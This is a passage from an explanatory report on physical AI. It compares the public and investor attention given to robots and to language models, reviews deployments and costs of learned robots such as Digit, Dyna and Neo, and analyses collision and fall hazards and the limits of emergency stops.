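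This wouldn't be very hard to check. Someone could count the stories about robots and about language models in the same newspapers over the same months, and note how many of the robot stories mention the model that controls the robot.

People search for ChatGPT far more than for robots. Ahrefs' *ChatGPT Gets Googled More Than YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, and TikTok* (2026) reports that worldwide searches for ChatGPT overtook those for YouTube in April 2025, 29 months after the chatbot's launch. Exploding Topics puts search volume at 110,000 for "AI robot" (*AI Robot*) and 12,100 for "home robot" (*home robot*). Ahrefs and Exploding Topics both sell marketing data and rely on their own estimates. KVN's *Top Artificial Intelligence (AI) topics that trended on Google Search* lists Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek among the AI topics that trended in 2025.

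These numbers probably exaggerate the gap. Many people search for "ChatGPT" to open it, so its total partly measures use, whereas hardly anyone searches for "AI robot" to use one. People who are curious about robots may also search for Optimus, Unitree or a brand of vacuum cleaner, and those searches wouldn't count towards the total for "AI robot". Searches for that phrase have grown by 2,300%, but from a base of under 5,000.

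Surveys provide even less evidence about public attention to physical AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has a chapter on public opinion that draws on surveys from more than 30 countries. The chapter's headings cover jobs, AI companions, trust and regulation, but not robots.

### Where the money goes

Investors' attention is easier to measure than the public's. Stanford HAI tracks private investment in AI companies. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* defines robotics more broadly, to include robots for farming, medicine and defence. A Chinese site's copy of the same PitchBook report, *2025年四季度机器人与物理人工智能风险投资趋势* (Javaheri, 2026), separates software from machines, apparently for the same year.

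| Category, 2025 | Investment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | $170.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Self-driving vehicles | $7.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Robotics | $7.8 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Robotics and physical AI, broadly defined | $27.6 billion | PitchBook |
| Robotics software and AI | $3.4 billion | Javaheri |

Generative AI therefore received about 22 times as much investment as robotics by the narrow definition and about six times as much by the broad one. The $3.4 billion for software is the closest of these figures to investment in robot foundation models, and generative AI received about 50 times that. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, more than PitchBook's total for all robotics start-ups worldwide.

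The gap may have changed since then. Axios (2026) reported that US companies of all kinds raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year. More than 81% of that money went into deals of at least $100 million, so a few large rounds for robot companies could change the proportions considerably.

Investment is also an imperfect guide to interest. Language models cost more to develop because developers train them with far more computing power, and language models already earn a lot of money. Relative to their sales, robot companies may be getting more than their share of investment.

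Language models do not obviously take money away from robots. Fortune (2025) reports that excitement about chatbots led investors to fund ambitious robotics start-ups, partly because the same technical advances help robots learn. Two years earlier, Lambert (2023) wrote in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that ChatGPT had shifted many people's focus to language models, but he thought this might help robotics. He expected the "shadow" of language models to protect robotics from hype, and researchers who had seen several rises and falls in the field told him that this wave felt different.

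### What experts write about

Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international review of AI risks. The report covers general-purpose AI, which it describes as performing tasks like generating text, images, audio or other data. It divides the risks into eight topics, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and effects on jobs, none of which is specifically about robots. Its account of current capabilities has one paragraph on VLAs, in the part on limitations. A table lists household work by robots among the things that most experts agree general-purpose AI can't do.

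The report covers robots only briefly because it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and robots that struggle to load a dishwasher are a long way from that frontier. But a short treatment can go out of date without many people noticing. The report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and in the one where rapid progress continues, AI can handle some physical tasks outside controlled environments. Figure announced its test in 30 rented homes seven months after the report came out. The scenario is loosely worded and Figure's numbers are self-reported, but robots may already be able to do roughly what this part of the scenario describes, more than three years early.

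The best-known chart of AI progress, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, leaves out robots. It shows how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to Bengio and colleagues, the 170 tasks behind it are all in software engineering or research. Epoch AI does track robots, and its review of 14 tasks is unusually detailed. But that review describes early 2026, and its estimates of computing power include no robot models after June 2025.

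Stanford HAI gives robots more space. Five of the 58 pages in its chapter on technical performance are about robots other than self-driving cars. Two cover benchmarks, two cover humanoids and one covers robot foundation models.

Even there, the most quotable number is misleading because it comes from a simulation. In its highlights, the chapter says robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks", compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks, and attributes the gap to the difference between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. The 12% comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which simulates 1,000 household activities based on a survey of the chores people wanted robots to do. The best team in a 2025 competition fully completed 12.4% of the tasks, and scored about 26% with partial credit. The gap between the RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K scores probably has more to do with task length,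 since RLBench's tasks are short and BEHAVIOR-1K's are long.

### Robots as a spectacle

Humanoid robots get plenty of attention. Vox's *Are humanoid robots all hype?* (2026) says they have been "everywhere lately" and mentions robots running half-marathons in Beijing and chasing wild boars off the streets of Warsaw. Pictures of humanoids also illustrate articles about AI in general. The blog Tentative Thoughts (2024), written by a robotics researcher, says that the public often sees robotics and AI as equivalent, and that people tend to imagine a robot when they talk about threats from AI. Some of the publicity robots get therefore comes from articles that aren't about robotics and may be about chatbots instead.

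The models inside robots get much less attention than the robots themselves. Someone could watch dozens of videos of humanoids running, and recognize Optimus and the Unitree G1, without ever having heard of π0 or vision-language-action models (VLAs).

Language models don't have this problem, because they have no body. When people pay attention to ChatGPT, they are looking at what the model produced, whereas with a robot they mostly see the machine. Brooks argues that a human shape makes people assume a robot has human abilities.

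This helps explain why some people complain that physical AI gets too little attention, usually meaning the models or the slow work of testing them, while others complain that it gets too much, usually meaning humanoids.

### China and the United States

Robots appear at larger public events in China than in the United States. In January 2025, Unitree's humanoids performed a folk dance with handkerchiefs at the Spring Festival Gala, a Lunar New Year show on state television that has one of the largest audiences in the world. Beijing has also hosted a half-marathon with humanoid robots and the World Humanoid Robot Games. The United States has no equivalent national event, and people mostly see American robots in videos from the companies that make them.

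China also makes most of the humanoids. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) found that the growth in production was highly concentrated there. Low prices let more people afford the machines. Stanford HAI lists a Unitree humanoid from $4,900, while the American-backed company 1X prices its Neo at about $20,000.

We can't tell from investment figures whether China favours robots over language models. Private investors put about $1.5 billion into generative AI in China in 2025, compared with $163.6 billion in the United States, but Stanford HAI doesn't break down its robotics total by country. Its figures also exclude state money. Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, so private investment alone is a poor measure of the country's priorities.

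Robots seem to be more prominent in public life in China than in the United States. But the attention still goes mostly to the machines rather than the models, since viewers learn no more about a robot's model from a rehearsed dance than from a company's video.

### Being able to try it

The most convincing explanation for the gap is that anyone can try a chatbot, and people who use a model every week have a reason to read about the next one. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and most of them need only a phone. Stanford HAI reports that the share of American adults who use generative AI rose from 48% to 56% in about a year.

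ChatGPT's history fits this explanation. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and developers could use improved versions of it before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT was easier to talk to, but the biggest change for the public was a free web page where anyone could type a question. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the launch, describes the launch as presumably the biggest event in decades of media reporting on AI. If technical ability alone attracted attention, much of the excitement should have come earlier.

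Robot foundation models don't yet have an equivalent of the web page that lets anyone try a language model, although some, including π0.5 and GR00T, are free to download. A software engineer at the company SEP had hoped that his experience building digital agents on language models would carry over to robots, but he found that the hardware was expensive, the tools were immature, and he needed to understand both machine learning and how robots' joints move. He compares robot models in 2025 with language models in 2018, and expects robot models to be nearly as accessible as language models in about five years.

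If access matters this much, robot skills should get more attention when people can try them through a product they already use. That is roughly what happened with GPT-6 Astra. People quickly began posting videos of it controlling robots. The example isn't conclusive, because a new OpenAI model would have been news anyway.

Neo could provide a cleaner test of whether access is the main cause. If it is, interest should rise in the months after large numbers of people can use a robot at home, even if the underlying model hasn't improved much.

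### What robotaxis show

Robotaxis are physical AI that the public can already use, and a passenger needs no technical knowledge.

| | ChatGPT | Robotaxis | Robots that handle objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to try one | Open a web page | Book a ride in certain cities | Buy or borrow a robot |
| Amount of use | 1.2 billion weekly users | About 450,000 weekly trips for Waymo | No comparable count |
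| Main public evidence | People's own use, plus shared tests | Rides, trip counts and crash reports | Videos and companies' own tests |

ChatGPT had about 2,700 users for every Waymo trip, though this compares people with trips, and the Waymo figure is from late 2025. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go gave about 11 million driverless rides in 2025, or roughly 210,000 a week. Although robotaxis are open to the public, only a tiny fraction of people have ridden in one.

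Robotaxis also arrived gradually. Waymo's paid trips in California grew from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week in late 2025, according to Stanford HAI. People all over the world never had the chance to try one and talk about it in the same week, as they could with ChatGPT. So the spread of robotaxis doesn't show whether access on that scale would make physical AI equally famous.

A better test would compare searches and local news in cities where a robotaxi service opens, such as Phoenix or Atlanta, with those in similar cities without one. If trying a robotaxi makes people more interested, both should rise more in the cities with the service. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Robotaxis would also attract some attention from people who never ride in them, because they use public roads. When Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco during the power cut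 of December 2025, any passer-by could film them, whereas at most a few people would see a robot get stuck in somebody's kitchen.

The difference in the quality of coverage is clearer. California requires robotaxi companies to report their trips, so Stanford HAI can chart them over time and discuss crash data as well. For humanoids, it finds that most milestones haven't happened yet and that companies describe intended uses instead of publishing verified data on operations. It also says little about European self-driving cars, because their operators don't publish comparable figures. Analysts can cover robotaxis in more detail because their trips are currently much easier to count than a humanoid's successful chores.

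### Release dates and shared scores

Another possible reason is that robotics has had no single event like the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which media researchers could use to divide the articles they studied into before and after. RT-2 came out in July 2023, π0 in October 2024 and Helix 2.5 in September 2026, and none of them changed what an ordinary person could do that day.

ChatGPT's launch date became famous because of what people did with ChatGPT afterwards. A launch date alone can't draw that much attention, since GPT-3 had one too. A company also can't create a "ChatGPT moment" by announcing one. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has announced one for robotics, and in response, Smart Industry's *Robotics isn't having its ChatGPT moment just yet* cited the persistent gap in training data.

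The lack of a shared score probably matters more, at least to investors and analysts. The Arena leaderboard gives each language model an Elo score based on people's votes on its answers. Scores like this made it easy to see that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was close to the best American models. By February it had briefly matched them. Fears that cheaper training would hurt existing businesses contributed to a temporary fall of more than a trillion dollars in the value of American technology companies.

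A robot model would probably not cause the same panic, even if panic were warranted. There are few independent tests of robot models, and companies measure success in different ways, so investors might not find out for months that a cheap Chinese model had caught up. Lambert made a similar point in 2023. People judge most language models by similar measures, whatever the models are used for, but a racing drone and a robot that tidies an office have different problems and different measures, which makes robotics harder to follow.

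Stanford HAI adds that physical tasks are inherently difficult to standardise. Surroundings vary, laboratories use different machines, and there may be several good ways to do the same job. A race avoids these problems by measuring only time, which may be one reason a robot half-marathon makes the news while a careful comparison of how well robots grasp objects doesn't.

Scores can't explain the public's attention, though. Most of the people who use ChatGPT have probably never looked at a leaderboard.

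### Weaker explanations

Roboticists have broken many promises, but this seems to affect the tone of coverage more than the amount, which is why journalists so often ask in headlines whether robots are hype. By Brooks's count, none of the executives' predictions about self-driving cars that were due by the end of 2025 came true, yet investors put $7.9 billion into self-driving vehicles that year, slightly more than into other robots. Humanoids also attract money despite their history. In 2023 Lambert was baffled by the amount, and didn't expect Tesla to make a mass-market robot within 15 years.

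Language models may also get more attention because their results are easier to check. Someone who sees a surprising answer from a chatbot can often ask it the same question and get a similar reply, but someone watching a surprising video of a robot can't repeat the test, and often can't even tell whether a person was controlling the machine. Ease of sharing explains less. Text is easy to quote and share, but so are videos of robots, as the one with the boars in Warsaw shows, and people can understand a video of a falling humanoid whatever language they speak.

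The leading AI laboratories put most of their effort into areas other than robotics. Robot models use far less computing power than frontier models, and unwire.hk has reported that OpenAI disbanded its robotics team. This surely reduces coverage, since journalists follow these companies closely, and people notice when Google or OpenAI shows a robot. But it doesn't explain why the laboratories favor language models. They do so partly because the data already exists and hundreds of millions of people want the product, which are also good reasons for the public to be more interested in language models.

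### Whether the attention is deserved

Physical AI may get less attention than language models, and deserve less, because language models are useful now and robot foundation models mostly aren't. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for help with their work or questions, while no robot can yet cook dinner and clean the kitchen afterwards.

In experiments described by Stanford HAI, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much Americans value generative AI by asking how much money they would accept to give up all of it for a month. The average among users in early 2026 was $125, or about $172 billion a year for the country. Researchers could not run the same experiment on robot foundation models, because hardly anyone has one.

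But attention doesn't follow usefulness very closely. A few people who value the tools highly raise the average, and the median user would have accepted only $11.40. In the 2025 experiments, the median was $3.40. Searches for ChatGPT overtook those for YouTube that same year, even though the typical user valued a month of it at only a few dollars.

A robot's usefulness predicts its fame even less well. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years. Figure's humanoid loaded about 90,000 parts in 11 months at a BMW factory, roughly a thousandth as many, but far more people have probably heard of Figure. Humanoids can also fill a stadium with spectators, while robot vacuum cleaners don't attract crowds even though there are 55 million of them.

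This supports Brooks's view that humanoids get too much attention. Interact Analysis found that humanoid production had far exceeded commercial use, and Stanford HAI says it remains unclear whether there will be enough demand for all the humanoids companies are building. Lambert thought the media focused too much on consumer robots, which he considered less likely to succeed as products.

Even if humanoids get too much attention, some of the money they attract pays for the models inside them. Figure sells a humanoid that people like to look at, and it also paid to test Helix 2.5 in 30 homes. A company that made plain industrial arms might have found it harder to raise the money for that.

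The argument from usefulness also suits consumers better than governments. A person choosing a product should care about what works today, but an official deciding whether to prepare for household robots needs to know how fast they are improving, because by the time they are useful to everyone it will be late to start. Some people therefore need to follow robot models closely, even if theField as a whole doesn't need as much attention as language models get.

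### What misplaced attention costs

Nobody has measured the harms of low attention, and some may be small. Press coverage doesn't change how well π0.7 folds laundry. Lambert's point that obscurity protects a field from hype is also serious, because researchers under less pressure to impress can work longer on problems that don't make good videos.

The clearest harm so far is that people who should be well informed can misunderstand what the evidence measured. A minister's adviser who read only the highlights in Stanford's chapter would wrongly believe that robots had been tried on real household tasks and had failed 88% of the time. An adviser who watched the half-marathon might wrongly conclude that robots were about to replace manual workers.

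Attention to robots' bodies may also steer too much investment toward hardware. If robots mainly lack a good model, as Karol Hausman argues, then $3.4 billion for software looks low out of the $27.6 billion PitchBook counted. But hands and batteries also need work, and the split is only a rough guide because many hardware companies develop their own models. A bigger danger is that investors disappointed by humanoids could also withdraw from companies whose parcel sorters or warehouse arms work well.

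Better numbers would help with this, but more coverage might not, since much of it would probably be more videos of humanoids. A company that sells household robots could publish how many hours the robots worked each month, how many chores they attempted, and how often a person had to take over. Robotaxi companies in California already publish some equivalent figures because the state requires it.

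## Where learned robots are at work and what they cost

Few robot companies publish figures like those California requires from robotaxi operators, so the evidence on working robots comes mostly from company statements and occasional financial filings. Robots already do a lot of work, but learned policies control only a small part of it.

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, and Epoch AI notes that most have limited autonomy. Arms that only replay stored movements also sell very well. FANUC, which makes welding arms of this kind, has annual revenue of about $6 billion, according to McCormick and Beard's *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (2026).

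Amazon's Vulcan arm is a better example of a robot that adapts. It picks items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip for a book or a bag of Skittles. It works at close to human speed and needs no breaks, so it can do more in a day than a person, but it is fixed in place and can't reach far. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that costs an estimated $300,000–500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. It is autonomous only while unloading, so an employee has to bring it to the right place.

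### Jobs with a track record

Some other robots have done enough work for companies to report totals. In the table below, the BMW figures come from International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026), the Digit figures from Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), and the rest from Epoch AI. Most of these figures originally came from the companies involved.

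| Robot and job | Work done | Reported quality | Control and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna's DYNA-1, folding napkins | Over 850 in a 24-hour run | 99.4% success | Learned policy, no interventions |
| Dyna at Monster Laundry, folding towels | Over 200,000 in three months, for 10 clients | 99% accepted | Learned policy, interventions not given |
| Humanoids at the battery maker CATL, inserting connectors | Not given | 99% success | Autonomous, interventions not given |
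| Figure's humanoid at BMW, loading parts | Over 90,000 in 11 months | Not given | Not given |
| Agility's Digit at GXO, moving storage boxes | Over 100,000 since 2024 | About 98% accuracy "while on-task" | Share of tasks that need a person not published |
| Loki's cleaning robots on campuses and in offices | Eight-hour shifts for over six months | Not given | Autonomous, with teleoperation for many unusual cases |

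Dyna has the strongest record of sustained work. In the napkin test, its robot got about five of 850 napkins wrong, and nobody had to step in. Laundry is a good first job because a badly folded napkin does no harm and someone can refold it later. The robot folded one napkin about every 100 seconds. This was supposedly 60% of a person's speed, but that would mean a person takes a full minute per napkin, so it is unclear how the two compare. The towel folding is better evidence of commercial value because customers were paying for it, though towels are much more uniform than a household's clothes.

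The connectors at CATL are very hard for robots to handle because they are attached to cables that twist and sag. If the company's claims of 99% reliability and human speed are right, this is an impressive use of humanoids.

Figure's robot loaded about 72 parts an hour during 1,250 hours of work at BMW. Those hours were spread over 11 months, an average of less than four hours a day. Like the other totals, these numbers don't show how often a person had to help.

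Loki's robots come closest to general cleaning, a service Epoch AI thinks hotels and offices would also pay for. One robot used the elevator to take a bag of rubbish out of a building, at about a tenth of a person's speed, but it couldn't close the bag because it has only one arm.

Chinese companies report good results on narrow factory jobs. According to Nexithon Technologies, the G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error and cut the time to make a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Such a regular job might not need a learned policy.

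### What Agility's accounts show

Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts, which show a much smaller business than its announcements suggest. Agility says it has deployed Digit at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). But its total revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from robot sales. Dynamo, a venture capital firm that analysed the accounts, uses a rental price of $8,500 a month for each robot. At that price, the revenue would cover only three or four robots for six months.

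Customers also report fewer robots than Agility does. The car-parts maker Schaeffler has said that three Digit robots work in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight.

The warehouse operator GXO has confirmed its deployment in Georgia, where Agility lists three robots. The robots pick up storage boxes and put them on a conveyor. The commercial contract began in June 2024, according to Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026), so 100,000 boxes is about 120 a day for the whole site. At a GXO warehouse in the Netherlands, 127 wheeled robots and a conveyor system handle 40,000–70,000 pieces of clothing a day (GXO, 2026). The two totals aren't directly comparable because a box can hold many pieces, but conventional automation clearly does far more work.

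GXO still plans to use Digit at two more sites from early 2027, which is a good sign, since it has seen the robots work. It is also hedging by testing humanoids from other companies. Its chief executive has said that GXO hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years.

Standard Bots, which sells plainer machines that customers can train, reported over 300 deployed robots in January 2026 and annualized sales of $24 million. Beard, who runs the company, argues, much as Goldberg does, that robots will become general-purpose by taking on slightly more varied jobs one at a time, with each customer paying for data on where the robot fails. The company's sales show that the early jobs can earn money, but not that they will lead to a general-purpose robot.

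### Who makes humanoids, and who buys them

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The five largest makers, led by AgiBot with 9,700 and Unitree with over 7,000, were all Chinese. Another 16,000 were shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

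Smart Analytics Global gives a different total for the first half: 19,100 humanoids, of which Chinese companies shipped more than 97% (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026)). Companies elsewhere shipped fewer than 600. Part of the difference between counts may come from robots with a humanlike torso on wheels, which AgiBot counts as humanoids. Unitree has objected to this for months.

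American companies don't publish a comparable total. Arab48's *أميركا في الفخّ الصيني* (2026) cites an estimate that Tesla, Figure and Agility each sold about 150 robots in 2025, and CGTN (2026) puts each company's shipments at 150 to 500. The sales estimate looks much too high for Agility. Dynamo found robot sales of $1.55 million in Agility's accounts for 2025, and Agility charged one buyer $210,000 per robot. At that price, it sold about seven. Agility had also placed robots with customers while keeping ownership of them, and the estimate may include those.

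For comparison, China shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

Most humanoids don't go to factories or warehouses. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, which implies roughly these numbers:

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
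|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Producing training data, and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Smart Analytics Global says that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments. This may be consistent with Counterpoint's figures, which also add up to 70% if "commercial" includes performances and guiding. The category may then include thousands of robots that dance or greet visitors. HSBC analyst Helen Fang disagrees, estimating that factories account for about half of Chinese demand.

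None of these counts shows what controls the robots. A dancing robot can replay a rehearsed routine, and a person may teleoperate a robot all day to produce training data. A robot in a factory may be there only for a trial. Counterpoint described factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter.

Fortune (2026), citing Morgan Stanley, reports that state-owned enterprises placed many of China's robot orders in 2025, worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in total, for power plants, data centres and entertainment. Companies and universities buy humanoids for research. The Chimelong group of theme parks, one of the newer customers, expects to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of 2026. Far fewer Chinese robots may reach American customers because the United States banned imports of some humanoids and four-legged robots made in China in late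 July, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026).

### A humanoid for the home

People already buy many household robots, but nearly all of them clean floors or mow lawns. The best-known attempt at a more general household robot is 1X's Neo, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X (2026) says it sold its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of opening orders in October 2025. It began full production in April 2026 and planned to ship the first robots to customers that year.

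Neo is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg, with a soft body to make contact with people safer. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a learned model called Redwood controls both its walking and its arm movements. The robot is meant to fold laundry, put things on shelves and tidy up by itself, on a schedule the owner sets, but the first owners will get one that can do only basic chores alone, with cooking blocked completely.

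If Neo doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset. The owner has to give the operator access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the video and lets owners mark rooms as off limits, though the operator can still see letters on a table. The company uses these sessions to train its model. Owners can refuse to share their data, but 1X's founder hopes the first buyers will share it.

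In one of the first press tests, Neo took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled all of these movements, so Karol Hausman's argument that robots mainly lack intelligence doesn't fit this case well. Practice or a better control system might help, but a better policy alone may not make Neo much faster than it is under human control.

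### The cost of a completed task

A robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in five hours. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the robot's price, how long it lasts and how often someone has to step in to help it.

Agility's managers told investors that one robot could bring in about $500,000 over five years. An order for 1,000 robots over three years is worth more than $300 million, although the money depends on Agility hitting milestones, according to GeekWire. Both figures come to about $100,000 per robot per year, which is close to a year's rental at the $8,500 monthly rate. Under rental contracts like these, the supplier can handle maintenance and repairs.

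Buying a robot for $210,000 and using it for five years would cost only $42,000 a year, but the buyer would then have to pay for upkeep. No Digit has yet worked for five years under a commercial contract, so the five-year lifetime is also a guess.

At $100,000 a year, a robot that works 20 hours every day costs about $13.70 an hour. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) puts Digit's current operating cost at $10–25 an hour, so this is a plausible figure. The cost of each completed task is then:

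cost per task = robot's hourly cost × hours per attempt + failure rate × cost of a rescue

For example, assume that a worker costs $30 an hour and does the task in one minute, for 50 cents. When the robot fails, it stands idle for five minutes while the worker fixes the problem and finishes the task. Each failure therefore costs $2.50 for the worker's time and $1.14 for the robot's idle time.

| Robot's success rate | Quarter of a person's speed | 60% of a person's speed | Same speed as a person |
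|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.91 | $0.38 | $0.23 |
| 99% | $0.95 | $0.42 | $0.26 |
| 98% | $0.99 | $0.45 | $0.30 |
| 95% | $1.10 | $0.56 | $0.41 |
| 90% | $1.28 | $0.74 | $0.59 |
| 80% | $1.64 | $1.11 | $0.96 |

The slowest robot costs more than the worker even if it never fails. At 60% of a person's speed, which is Epoch AI's estimate for DYNA-1 folding napkins, the robot breaks even at a success rate of about 97%. At a person's speed, it breaks even at about 93%. In both cases, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% makes the robot cheaper than the worker, though the difference may look small in a demonstration.

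The time a rescue takes matters just as much. If it took one minute instead of five, the robot at 60% speed could fail about one time in six and still break even. Companies therefore have good reason to start with tasks where mistakes are easy to fix, or to have a remote operator who can take over without walking across the building.

The hourly cost also depends heavily on working hours. At the same annual price, a robot that works eight hours a day, five days a week, costs about $48 an hour, or 80 cents a task even at human speed and with no failures. Twenty hours a day is realistic for an arm plugged into the wall, but harder for a humanoid. Neo's battery lasts four hours, and Sacra lists a four-hour battery as a future improvement to Digit. Some robots have batteries that can be swapped quickly, but the warehouse still needs 20 hours of suitable work a day.

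GXO has fallen far short of these ideal conditions. If it had three Digits from June 2024 and paid $100,000 a year for each, moving 100,000 boxes cost about $7 per box. GXO hasn't disclosed what it pays, and it may have had fewer robots at first, but the estimate helps explain why its chief executive is still waiting for a return.

Cheaper hardware would change the calculation. Unitree's G1 costs $13,500, or about 37 cents an hour if it runs 20 hours a day for five years. At that hourly cost, it could break even with a success rate of about 81%, even at a quarter of a person's speed, because rescues would account for nearly all the cost. This estimate leaves out maintenance, and nobody has shown that a G1 could survive such heavy use. Fortune quotes an assessment that humanoids are "fragile in operation".

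In a home, the owner has to step in when the robot fails. If Neo saved its owner half an hour of housework a day, a subscription would cost about $33 for each hour saved. If the owner spent ten minutes a day fixing its mistakes, the cost would rise to about $50 an hour. Some people would pay that to avoid laundry, but many could hire a cleaner for less.

### Effects on physical jobs

There are still too few learned robots to have had much effect on employment. Based on Counterpoint's figures, about 3,900 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses. If every one of them worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of a person's speed, they would do the work of about 2,400 people on eight-hour shifts, compared with the more than 150,000 people GXO alone employs.

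In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Agility argued that robots fill vacancies and help businesses grow, rather than taking jobs. It cited Amazon's experience with an older kind of warehouse robot. Amazon had about 88,000 employees in 2012, when it bought the robot maker Kiva. Over the next 13 years, it deployed more than a million robots and hired another 1.4 million people.

This shows that a company can add robots and workers at the same time, but not that the robots created the jobs. Amazon's sales also grew enormously, and it might have hired more people without the robots. Amazon's growth may also have eliminated jobs at other shops. The many vacancies that Agility cites don't prove that workers are unavailable, because warehouse jobs have high turnover and each departure creates a vacancy. Agility benefits if senators believe that robots don't replace people.

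Robots create some jobs directly, such as operating 1X's robots remotely and recording training data. There could be fewer of these jobs as the robots improve, since 1X expects its model to need less help after each session.

Larger effects are still only forecasts. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that companies will ship more than 510,000 humanoids worldwide in 2030. JPMorgan expects the United States alone to make 300,000–400,000 that year, according to Gunn's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (2026). If both were right, American factories would make well over half of the world's humanoids by 2030, up from perhaps 3% in early 2026.

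## How learned robots can cause harm and what limits it

A caged welding arm can hurt only someone who enters the cage, but a robot that tidies a living room shares the floor with children and visitors, so its owner has to rely on other kinds of protection. There appears to be no public register of injuries from robots with learned policies, and the evidence on harm comes from scattered incidents, lawsuits and laboratory tests.

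### Collisions and falls

A robot can injure someone by hitting them, crushing them against something or falling on them. The energy of a moving object is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. In a fall, the energy comes from the robot's own weight. If a robot of height H topples stiffly, like a plank, its centre of mass drops by about half its height and releases this much energy:

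E = m × g × H/2

1X's Neo weighs 30 kg and is 1.68 metres tall. A fall from standing would release about 247 joules, which is its mass times g (the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s²) times half its height, or 30 × 9.81 × 0.84. Its head would hit the floor at roughly 7 metres per second, given by √(3gH), where H is its height.

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| 5 kg of robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s | 0.2 J |
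| The same arm at 1 m/s | 2.5 J |
| A 30 kg robot walking into someone at 1.4 m/s | 29 J |
| A 30 kg robot, 1.68 m tall, falling over | 247 J |
| A 70 kg robot, 1.75 m tall, falling over | 601 J |
| A 30 kg robot sprinting at the pace of the men's 100 m world record | 1,600 J |

A light humanoid like Neo carries about eight times as much energy when it falls as when it walks into someone. If a person's body stopped Neo's fall over 5 cm, the average force would be about 4,900 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, guidance from 2016 for robots that work beside people, suggests at most 65 newtons of steady force on the face and 140 on the hand. The comparison is rough because the floor and the robot's soft covering would absorb some of the energy, but padding would have to reduce the force greatly to close that gap. A robot twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far,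 so it lands with 16 times the energy.

In November 2025 CNBC reported on a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He claimed that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims. The same month AIdol, a Russian humanoid, fell on its face during its public debut in Moscow, apparently without hurting anyone.

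### Why switching off can make things worse

The joints of an industrial arm usually have brakes that springs hold shut. Electricity keeps the brakes open while the arm is working, so if the power goes off, the brakes close and the arm stops where it is. This is why a factory can install a red button that cuts the power and teach everyone to press it. But someone pinned by the arm stays pinned, and some grippers drop what they are holding.

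A standing humanoid stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power with an emergency stop button can make it fall. A draft of a new standard describes such machines as robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power" (ISO). Brakes in the joints wouldn't help much, because a robot with locked legs still topples over. People are also most likely to press the button when the robot is close to somebody, which is when a fall does the most harm.

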